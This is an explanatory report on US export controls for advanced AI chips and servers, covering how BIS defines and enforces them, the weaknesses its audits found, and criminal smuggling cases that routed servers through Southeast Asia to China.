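# Enforcement of export controls on AI chips and servers, and firms that violate them repeatedly

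## Which chips and servers are restricted, and what counts as an export?

US export controls on AI chips require suppliers to get a government licence before providing the most powerful AI processors, or servers built around them, to certain countries and companies. China is the main target. Data centres use these processors to train and run AI models. The American firms Nvidia and AMD design the ones most relevant to these controls, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the great majority of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) provides their legal basis and sets the maximum penalties.

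In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, leaves earlier regulations unchanged and does not alter which chips need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) therefore calls AI chips and servers "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". Some agencies still write "AI", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

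### Export, re-export and in-country transfer

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines three kinds of transaction. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, so a server can need a new licence even if it isn't moved.

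If a dealer in California ships a server to a buyer in Singapore, that is an export. If the buyer sends it on to Malaysia, that is a re-export, and if the Malaysian recipient passes it to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. Sending it from there to China is a second re-export. Each step may need its own authorisation, even if the person taking it is a foreigner who has never dealt with an American. If the original shipment is only passing through Singapore on its way to China, the law treats it as an export to China.

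An item that is "subject to the EAR" is under BIS's jurisdiction, but it does not necessarily need a licence. Whether a sale needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

### Why US rules still apply abroad

The simplest ground for jurisdiction is origin. All US-origin items are subject to the EAR wherever they are, and resale does not end this.

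BIS's de minimis rule exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled US content. The usual ceiling is 25% of the item's value, but it drops to 10% for goods bound for countries in groups E:1 and E:2, which include states that the US government regards as supporters of terrorism. A $100,000 machine with $20,000 of controlled US parts would therefore normally be exempt if shipped to China but not if shipped to Iran. Some items, including certain high-performance computers, are not exempt however small their share of controlled US content.

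Firms can misjudge a product's origin before they consider the percentages. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the case of Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment and moved some assembly and testing to South Korea. According to BIS, the company's compliance staff applied an import-law test of origin and treated the equipment as foreign-made, although it was still a US product under export rules. The company settled the allegations in February 2026.

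For a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan, where origin and content don't settle whether the EAR applies, BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule. A foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is such a product. BIS has several versions of the rule for different goods and buyers. The advanced computing version covers the AI chip categories and applies when the supplier knows that the item is going to any location worldwide, which is practically always the case. Nvidia's and AMD's advanced AI processors fall under it wherever they are made, as Tom's Hardware notes in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

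According to the National Law Review (2026), a foreign-made AI chip that is subject to the EAR remains so after a manufacturer puts it into a foreign-made board or server. A Taiwanese chip can therefore be under US jurisdiction in a server that a Malaysian firm assembled and a Singaporean dealer sold, even if no part of the server was ever in the United States. BIS also enforces its rules on foreign-made products against companies in allied countries. In June 2026 it penalised the German company Robert Bosch over sensors and automotive software that two German subsidiaries had produced with the help of US-derived equipment. According to BIS, Bosch knew the products were for the Chinese firm Huawei or its affiliates.

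### The control categories and total processing performance

BIS gives each controlled product an Export Control Classification Number. AI chips are in 3A090, where paragraph .a covers the most powerful chips and paragraph .c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that supplies them with data. Computers that contain such chips, mainly servers, are in 4A090. Entries ending in ".z", such as 5A992.z, cover products that already had another classification (for their encryption functions, for example) but are or contain the same restricted hardware.

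What puts a chip into 3A090 is mainly its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

An Nvidia H100, the standard AI processor of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The formula multiplies by bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. The H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second at 8 bits, but 1,978 × 8 gives the same score, so a supplier can't lower the chip's TPP by reporting the slower 16-bit speed.

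Since late 2023, the main threshold for 3A090.a has been a TPP of 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also covered if its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. Without this second test, a buyer could get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips.

BIS now measures whole data centres in the same unit. Its November 2026 rule on remote access sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, which *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) converts to about 750 H100s. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* (VOA) converts it to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which would be around 36,000 TPP each.

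### Countries, parent companies and the Entity List

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and one country can be in several. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. China includes Hong Kong in these groups, while the chip rules name Macau separately. Group D:1 covers countries of national security concern, and D:4 covers those of concern over missile technology. Cambodia, for example, left D:5 in February 2026 but stayed in D:1. Advanced AI chips need a licence for countries in any of these groups and, since November 2026, for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions.

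BIS also looks at where the buyer or its "ultimate parent" (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) has its headquarters, because a Chinese company could otherwise buy through a subsidiary in a country outside the groups. If the headquarters of either is in Macau or a D:5 country, the sale needs a licence wherever the buyer is. The requirement dates from November 2023, but there was enough uncertainty about it that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 to confirm it, as Tolomia (2026) reports. For this purpose, a data centre in Johor with a parent in Beijing is a Chinese customer. The test does not treat a Malaysian-owned data centre as Chinese if it only rents its chips to a Beijing firm, and the November 2026 rule addressed this gap.

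Under BIS's Entity List, supplying named foreign parties with some or all items subject to the EAR requires a licence. BIS usually reviews applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that it will refuse unless the applicant can show a strong reason not to. BIS gives some listed firms a "Footnote 4" designation, which extends the licence requirement to a wider range of foreign-made goods.

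A listing long applied only to the named firm, not to its unlisted subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended listings to any company at least half owned by listed firms. During trade talks with China, it then suspended this "Affiliates Rule" until 9 November 2026 (BIS 2025), and has since extended the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026). An unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese firm can therefore still buy many American goods without a licence, but not advanced AI chips, because the headquarters test still applies to it.

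### How the chip rules have changed since 2022

- October 2022: BIS released the first controls on advanced computing chips and on computers that contain them, along with controls on chip manufacturing.
- October 2023: in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency revised the technical limits and extended the controls to more countries. The changes took effect that November.
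- December 2024: BIS added further foreign direct product rules.
- January 2025: in its last days the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. A day later BIS issued a separate rule on the checks that chip foundries and packaging firms must make of their customers, which is still in effect.
- May 2025: the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
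- January 2026: BIS opened a route for licensing some AI chips to China.
- November 2026: BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, and added the controls on remote access and on the five countries named above.

The Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into three tiers. Those in the first would have been exempt from licensing, those in the second could have expected approval, and those in the third, including China, could have expected refusal. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS abandoned the rule two days earlier and never enforced it. The rule still remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the result as a lack of clarity, because parts of the rule restated older guidance and companies could not tell whether those parts still applied.

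### What may be licensed for China today

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to send advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Less advanced chips also qualify, but the more powerful generations that Nvidia now sells elsewhere do not.

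The applicant must certify that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States, delay American orders, or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American buyers. The Chinese customer must screen its users to keep unauthorised parties from reaching the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment before it leaves.

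This last condition means that chips from Taiwan have to pass through the United States, where they incur a 25% import tariff, on their way to China (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for the same chip if a supplier ships it to China from a third country, or if the buyer is a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. A Chinese firm may therefore have a better chance of getting a licence for its data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

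The US government has used the new route freely, approving nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional figures in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Tencent alone received permission to buy 150,000, as Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Far fewer have reached the mainland, because Beijing restricts H200 imports and approves them case by case. In November 2026, about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, but announced on 17 November, without giving a public reason, that it was no longer shipping these products there. US law still allows licences for the H200, the MI325X and weaker chips.

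The controls are meant to slow AI development in China, especially for military purposes, by limiting its supply of the computing power that advanced AI needs. The main objection comes from chipmakers. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has argued that shutting American firms out of China hands the market to Chinese competitors. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, similarly defended the H200 policy by arguing that controlled sales strengthen American technology. Chinese chips have taken over much of their home market, as James (2026) describes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. But they kept that share after Washington allowed H200 sales, protected by Beijing's own import limits, which is evidence against the idea that American sales would keep China dependent on American chips. The earlier controls may have pushed Beijing into limiting imports, in which case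 the objection was sounder in 2022 than it is now.

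## Who enforces the rules, and how are violations found?

BIS has an enforcement branch separate from its licensing branch. Its special agents investigate suspected violations and have full federal police powers. Its analysts, whom BIS calls export compliance specialists, search trade records for suspicious shipments. Its export control officers, posted at US embassies and consulates, visit foreign buyers.

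BIS can bring a civil case and impose a penalty itself, but only the Justice Department can prosecute a crime. Two agencies of the Department of Homeland Security also take part. Homeland Security Investigations looks into smuggling of every kind and often works on export cases with BIS. Customs and Border Protection officers can open and hold outgoing cargo at ports and airports. GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted six agencies that had helped the Commerce Department develop and enforce the chip rules.

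Investigators and prosecutors divide the work. In a recent case, agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) co-led the investigation of an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion of servers made by the American firm Supermicro to China, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*. Federal prosecutors in New York then charged three people in March 2026.

None of these agencies can search a building outside the United States on its own authority. They need the host government and the company to cooperate, although BIS can pressure a company by restricting its access to American goods.

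### How a case begins

Some cases start with a tip from an employee, a competitor or a foreign government. BIS can pay for such information, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), a draft budget bill, lists awards to informers under ECRA among the bureau's permitted expenses. Other cases start with a voluntary self-disclosure, in which a firm reports its own possible violation in the hope of a lower penalty. These disclosures mostly reveal mistakes by companies that want to comply, since deliberate smugglers have little reason to come forward.

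BIS also looks for cases itself by searching shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia* (2026) describes specialists searching millions of shipping records largely by hand, using spreadsheets. BIS's case system can't merge data from different sources or pick out risky transactions. One specialist searched the previous 12 months, while another went back five years. Most of those interviewed did not know about or did not use BIS's guidelines for choosing targets. The audit covered Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, but BIS uses the same case system for China.

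Exporters file electronic records for goods that leave the United States, but an AI server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia produces no such record. So BIS has to learn about the shipment from the manufacturer, a foreign customs service or an informant.

Once agents have a lead, they ask for documents. The EAR require companies to keep records of their export transactions for five years and to produce them on request. BIS can also issue subpoenas. Agents can then compare the declared buyer with the company that paid and the address where the goods arrived.

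### Warning letters to suppliers and stopped shipments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can warn a supplier about a customer before an investigation ends. Its *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) covers several private notices, which place different obligations on the recipient.

A "red flag" letter informs a company that one of its customers may have illegally re-exported or transferred items of the same type the company has sold it. The letter doesn't ban further sales, but the company must investigate and find positive evidence that dispels the suspicion, and it should record how it reached its decision. If it can't resolve the doubt, it should drop the sale or apply for a licence.

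A red flag letter also makes it hard for a supplier to plead ignorance later. Under the EAR, "knowledge" of a circumstance includes awareness that it is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids the facts. BIS treats a sale made despite an unresolved warning as an aggravating factor.

An "is-informed" letter goes further by creating a licence requirement. It lists the items and the recipients, destinations or activities covered, and the company breaks the law if it goes ahead without a licence. BIS can use these letters to impose a control before writing a general rule. It did this in August 2022 with Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, several weeks before publishing the first chip controls.

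BIS has two milder tools. In a Project Guardian request, it asks a company to watch for a particular buyer or for enquiries about a particular product, to refuse or at least suspend any such order, and to call the local BIS office. In a "supplier list" letter, it names foreign companies that it suspects of diversion, whether or not the recipient has dealt with them. The recipient should check any transaction with those companies for red flags.

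These notices bind or warn only the companies that receive them, so a customer that loses one supplier can try another that hasn't received one. The Entity List is public and applies to every supplier, so it doesn't have this weakness.

Officers can also detain or seize goods. They detain a shipment while they find out whether it needs a licence, and the exporter will usually have to show a licence or explain what the product is and who is buying it before they release it. If the government seizes the goods, the owner may lose them permanently unless it contests the seizure successfully. Neither action is a finding that the exporter broke the law. Both are most useful while the goods are still in the United States, and many AI servers never enter the country.

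### End-use checks

In an end-use check, an official visits the foreign buyer to see whether it is genuine and has the goods. BIS calls a visit before shipment a pre-license check and a visit afterwards a post-shipment verification.

A specialist first picks a shipment or buyer and gets approval for the check. BIS then notifies the company, its government or both, and arranges the visit through the US embassy. The officer inspects the goods, collects evidence and recommends one of three ratings:

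- Favourable: the buyer is using the item in line with the licence and the regulations.
- Unfavourable: there are signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorised use.
- Unverified: the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused access or the officer could not find it.

A supervisor in the United States decides the final rating. If the rating is unfavourable, the specialist must open an investigative lead and put the company on an internal watch list, so its later licence applications get closer screening. An unverified rating also puts the company on the watch list, and can put it on the public Unverified List.

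BIS recorded 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 as mainly concerning Russia or Belarus. Of these, 544 ended with a favourable rating, 38 with an unfavourable one and 94 unverified. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that specialists had opened no lead after seven of the 38 unfavourable checks. They had also left 15 companies with unverified results off the watch list, and added another 19 only after the auditors asked. In one case, a company that supposedly received goods in Hong Kong did not answer BIS and had no premises there. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, so American suppliers who checked the list would not have found it there.

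The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), a second audit, covered China and Hong Kong. It found that BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports for a post-shipment check in fiscal 2024, or roughly one in 10,000. Most exports need no licence, so the low rate does not by itself prove neglect. The delays in checks that BIS had already approved are more damaging. Of the 642 it approved over five years, 99 were still open when the auditors looked, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. Management learned of the problem from the audit. BIS objected to the finding that its enforcement in China was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of that work, but it accepted both recommendations.

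The rate in China matters less for AI chips, because someone diverting servers there would not normally declare China as the destination. Checks would be more useful in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, which neither audit examined separately.

### What an inspection can establish about a warehouse or data centre

An officer who visits a warehouse can confirm that the company exists and that it has servers of the right model there that day. The officer can also compare their serial numbers with the supplier's records. Without this comparison, a dealer could show inspectors the same servers for several orders.

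The officer can make the comparison only with the paperwork. Specialists try to get it from the exporter before a visit, but BIS does not require them to. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 lacked the supporting records or evidence in the case system. Specialists later supplied additional documents for 79 of the 111, but for seven they could not find anything, including the officer's report of the visit.

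Even if the label on a server matches, the officer has to check that the processors are still inside by opening the machine or, if it is running, having the operator display the serial numbers of its chips. A fairly small sample can be enough. If a tenth of the servers at a site are empty shells and the officer opens 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one shell is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This only works if the officer chooses the machines, because a dishonest host could pick intact ones. Advance notice also gives such a host time to prepare. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that participants in the scheme used deception during an inspection in December 2025.

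A working data centre is somewhat better evidence than a stack of crates, because the equipment is harder to fake and to move. But the officer can't tell by looking at the racks whether the customers renting the chips are local or in Beijing, or whether the chips have been transferred to a new owner within the country. To identify the users, the officer needs contracts, payment records and access logs.

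A favourable rating therefore mainly reflects conditions on the day of the visit. The buyer may move the servers the following week, and BIS would not notice without a second visit or some form of continuous tracking.

### How a case ends

*Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* contains the guidelines that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to decide how to respond to an apparent violation. If the evidence is too weak or the conduct too minor, BIS takes no action. In that case, a company that reported itself receives a letter closing the investigation.

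If BIS believes that a company may have committed a violation that doesn't warrant a penalty, it can send the company a warning letter. Unlike the letters that warn suppliers about customers, this one describes the recipient's own apparent violation and urges it to comply. The letter is not a final decision that the company broke the law, but BIS can return to the matter if it learns more, and it considers past warning letters if the company comes under investigation again.

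More serious conduct can lead to a civil case. BIS often begins with a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives the company a chance to settle. If the two sides can't agree, BIS issues a formal charging letter and the case goes to an administrative law judge. BIS may then add violations that it left out of the proposal and seek a larger penalty than its settlement guidelines provide for, which gives companies a good reason to settle early. In less serious cases, BIS can settle without a fine if the company agrees to conditions such as staff training.

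BIS can also refer a case to the Justice Department for criminal prosecution. A company may face both prosecution and a civil penalty for the same conduct.

Cases generally take four to five years to close, according to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General. BIS had closed seven of the 290 Russia and Belarus cases it opened during the audit period. If AI chip cases take four to five years, those about shipments from the first months after the October 2022 controls would only be ending about now. A small number of completed AI chip cases is therefore weak evidence that few violations took place.

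### What BIS did in fiscal 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security reported the following totals for fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025:

| Action | Number |
|---|---:|
| End-use checks, in 73 countries | 1,840 |
| – before shipment | 54 |
| – after shipment | 1,786 |
| Warning letters | 455 |
| Detentions | 705 |
| Seizures | 232 |
| Denial orders following a criminal conviction | 29 |
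| Criminal convictions of people and companies | 65 |
| Completed civil cases | 53 |

A denial order bars a party from taking part in exports subject to the EAR.

About 97% of the checks took place after the goods had shipped, when an inspector can discover a diversion but usually can't prevent it. Only 54 took place before shipment, compared with the roughly 30,500 licence applications that BIS processed in calendar year 2025.

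These totals cover everything that BIS regulates. The convictions include people who sent firearms to Mexico, aircraft parts to Venezuela and toxins to China, and a man who supplied drones to drug smugglers. BIS does not separate AI chips from other goods in the totals or give the results of the 1,840 checks, so the totals cannot be used to work out how many AI servers inspectors looked for or how many they failed to find. A rise in seizures could come from either more smuggling or better detection.

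### Staff and money

BIS's enforcement branch is small for a worldwide job. The official who runs it told Congress that it had $87 million in fiscal 2025 (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration asked for an increase from $122 million to $301 million. Kessler (2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*) told Congress that this would pay for an increase from 299 to 669 positions, and from 25 to 65 enforcement officials overseas. Roll Call (2026) reported that 290 of the new positions would be for enforcement agents.

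There seem to be too few inspectors abroad. Fortune (2024), citing a Senate report, put the number of export control officers at 11. Kessler's figure of 25 may include other staff. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 1,600 checks in fiscal 2025, or 88% of the total. If there were still 11 officers, each did almost 150 checks that year, or nearly three a week, which leaves little time for opening servers and reading contracts. Other US officials do some of the remaining checks. In a study of firearms exports, GAO found that this could create a conflict of interest, because trade-promotion staff may have to inspect a distributor whose business they have been encouraging.

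It is less clear that 669 is the right number. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that the enforcement branch grew from 171 positions in fiscal 2013 to 247 in fiscal 2024, but BIS had not made a workforce plan for the whole bureau since 2016 and instead worked out its needs one budget at a time. More staff would also not fix the case system or the missing procedures. In 2020, the inspector general had already criticised inconsistent selection and checks left open for years, and the guides BIS wrote in response only explained how to enter data.

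Congress has been receptive but has not yet provided the money. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would give the whole bureau $450 million, up from $235 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed about $414 million in its November draft. Kessler's requested increases, including those for licensing and tariff investigations, total about $211 million. The House figure would cover roughly all of them, while the Senate figure would fall about $30 million short.

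Neither bill is law. By 30 November the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that a stopgap law keeps agency funding largely at fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) says the most likely next step is another stopgap lasting until February or March. Unless lawmakers make an exception for BIS, its enforcement branch would then operate on roughly its old budget for about half of fiscal 2027.

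## How do restricted chips reach China through other countries?

US prosecutors have described a similar method in several smuggling cases since 2025. A company orders chips or servers and gives the supplier a false end user in a country to which the goods can be exported without a licence. The goods go to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand and then on to mainland China or Hong Kong, with false paperwork at some stage. Most of this account comes from indictments and criminal complaints, which are accusations, and only a few defendants have pleaded guilty.

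The method depended on export rules that were looser for some countries than for China. Until November 2026, a supplier could usually send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand without a licence. A genuine sale to a Malaysian-owned data centre was therefore legal, but the same shipment was illegal if the exporter knew that the chips would go on to China. Packing lists don't show what the people involved knew, so prosecutors rely heavily on bank transfers and private messages to prove it.

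### The pattern that prosecutors allege

The buyers in these cases often had little or no other business. Janford Realtor, a Florida company, never took part in a property deal, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Hao Global, in Texas, was inactive for ten years before it began buying Nvidia chips. Two people founded ALX Solutions in California shortly after the first chip controls came into force, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*.

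When suppliers ask who will use the chips, the buyer or an associate allegedly names a company in a permitted country. In a Georgia case, a defendant signed a certificate stating that 750 servers were not destined for China. The named company may be real, and it may be a freight forwarder, a business that arranges transport for others and has no obvious use for AI servers. ALX Solutions sent at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia.

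Smugglers can also mislabel the goods. Prosecutors allege that workers in one scheme replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and that the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts.

The payments often don't match the export paperwork. ALX Solutions received nothing from the companies to which it was supposedly exporting, but it received money from companies in Hong Kong and China, including a single $1 million payment in January 2024. The Florida defendants allegedly received $3.89 million from China. Schemes can also route payments through a third country, so this evidence isn't always available. In the largest of the California cases, prosecutors traced $176 million to two companies in Malaysia.

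These cases are probably not representative of the trade as a whole. Most involve goods that had left the United States or were about to leave, because direct shipments from Taiwan to Southeast Asia are harder for American agents to trace.

### The criminal cases

#### ALX Solutions, California

In August 2025, federal agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, two Chinese nationals living near Los Angeles. The complaint accuses them of using ALX Solutions to export tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips and other technology to China without a licence between October 2022 and July 2025. The label on a December 2024 shipment misstated the type of chip inside. According to the Justice Department, agents found messages on the defendants' phones about sending chips through Malaysia to evade US law. The original charge, violating the Export Control Reform Act, carries up to 20 years in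 prison.

At least one of the two has apparently admitted guilt. *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reported that a Chinese national from Southern California pleaded guilty to conspiracy in January 2026, in a Los Angeles case that also involved "tens of millions of dollars" of AI chips. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reported that a California federal court sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day on 12 June for the same kind of conspiracy. Both reports fit the ALX case.

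#### Janford Realtor, Florida

In November 2025, agents arrested Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen. Ho and Li controlled Janford Realtor, and Raymond ran an electronics company in Alabama that allegedly supplied it with chips. The indictment describes four exports to China through Malaysia and Thailand:

- In the first two, between October 2024 and January 2025, the group allegedly delivered 400 Nvidia A100 chips.
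- The third and fourth involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200s. Law enforcement stopped both.

In an early press report, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, Maruccia wrote that the 50 H200s had reached China. This is probably wrong, because the government is asking the court for permission to keep the chips, which it could hardly do if they were in China.

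All four defendants are charged with conspiracy, violating ECRA, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. Ho and Raymond also face separate money-laundering counts. A few weeks after the arrests, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. FOX 13's *Weeks after Tampa indictments over AI chip smuggling, Trump authorizes exports* reported that the prosecution would continue. The policy change does little to help the defendants legally, because exporting an H200 to China still requires a licence and they had never applied for one. But it may make it harder for prosecutors to persuade a jury that the chips were dangerous.

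#### Operation Gatekeeper, Texas

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global LLC, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the US attorney in Houston, the investigation produced the first convictions for diverting AI chips. Hsu and his company exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

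According to court documents described in Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, Hsu ordered $160.8 million of chips from a supplier in North Carolina and paid for $53 million of them. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the United States without a licence. In November 2024 he went to North Carolina to inspect his first purchase, worth $10.8 million. Those chips left for Singapore thirteen days later and went on to Hong Kong. Commerce Department agents stopped a later shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025.

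The money for the scheme came from China. KEDT (2025), a public broadcaster in Texas, quotes the US attorney as saying Hsu received more than $50 million in transfers tied to China, some of them from a logistics company in Hong Kong. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, and he faced up to ten years in prison.

Prosecutors also charged two men who have not admitted guilt. Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, is charged with conspiring to smuggle. He allegedly organised the SANDKYAN relabelling. An undercover agent watched workers do it in a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. Benlin Yuan, who headed the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, is charged with conspiring to violate ECRA. He allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips, agreed to tell them not to mention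 China, and discussed what false story might persuade the authorities to release detained goods. Both men were in custody in December 2025.

#### The Thai orders, Georgia

In March 2026, prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle goods and violate export controls. No chips reached China in this case. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes how suppliers' own checks hindered the alleged scheme.

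In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware company for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company. 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for China. He paid over $20 million in January 2024. When the hardware company prepared a compliance review, English asked it to include Zheng and Kelly in the emails. The company replied that Zheng's firm was in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai buyer on the list. The chip manufacturer then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through.

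English allegedly tried again in April 2024, with a different Thai company and an order for 500 servers, but that attempt also failed. Prosecutors have text messages in which English appears to say that he had faked company documents and Zheng told Kelly not to mention China when looking for partners. If the messages are genuine, the defendants will have difficulty arguing that they misunderstood the rules.

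The suppliers could stop the scheme without uncovering all of it, just by insisting on proof that the Thai customer was real. But two years passed between the failed orders and the arrests, and a less careful supplier might have filled the orders in that time.

#### Earthmade Computer, California

On 1 October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in City of Industry, near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) alleges that he smuggled servers worth more than $300 million to China. An FBI official alleged that he had sold them to the Chinese government.

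The charges cover 2023 and 2024. According to The Business Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, prosecutors say that Lui and others gave American manufacturers false documents about where servers were going, shipped the servers to Malaysia and Singapore, and sent them on from there. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes an order for 27 servers with H100 chips, priced at about $7.6 million. A packing list showed the servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone to China.

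That email, if genuine, suggests that the group meant to deceive the American suppliers and saw less need to hide the destination from Malaysian officials. Lui faces one count each of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. Prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail because he might flee. The allegations remain unproven.

### Seventeen defendants in six investigations

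On 16 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the count covers charges under the Trump administration. The departments gave the figure in a joint statement about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that they are investigating but have not charged, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

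The five investigations above account for 14 defendants. The other three are the people the Justice Department charged in the Supermicro case. One of them, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

| Investigation | Defendants | Alleged transit countries | Latest known position |
|---|---:|---|---|
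| ALX Solutions | 2 | Singapore, Malaysia | Apparently one guilty plea in January 2026 and a sentence of a year and a day in June |
| Janford Realtor | 4 | Malaysia, Thailand | Prosecution continuing in December 2025 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | 4 | Singapore, Malaysia (Hsu's shipments) | Hsu and Hao Global guilty by plea; Gong and Yuan charged |
| Thai orders | 3 | Thailand | Charged in March 2026 |
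| Supermicro | 3 | Southeast Asia | Sun guilty by plea; two others charged |
| Earthmade Computer | 1 | Malaysia, Singapore | Charged in October 2026 |
| **Total** | **17** | | |

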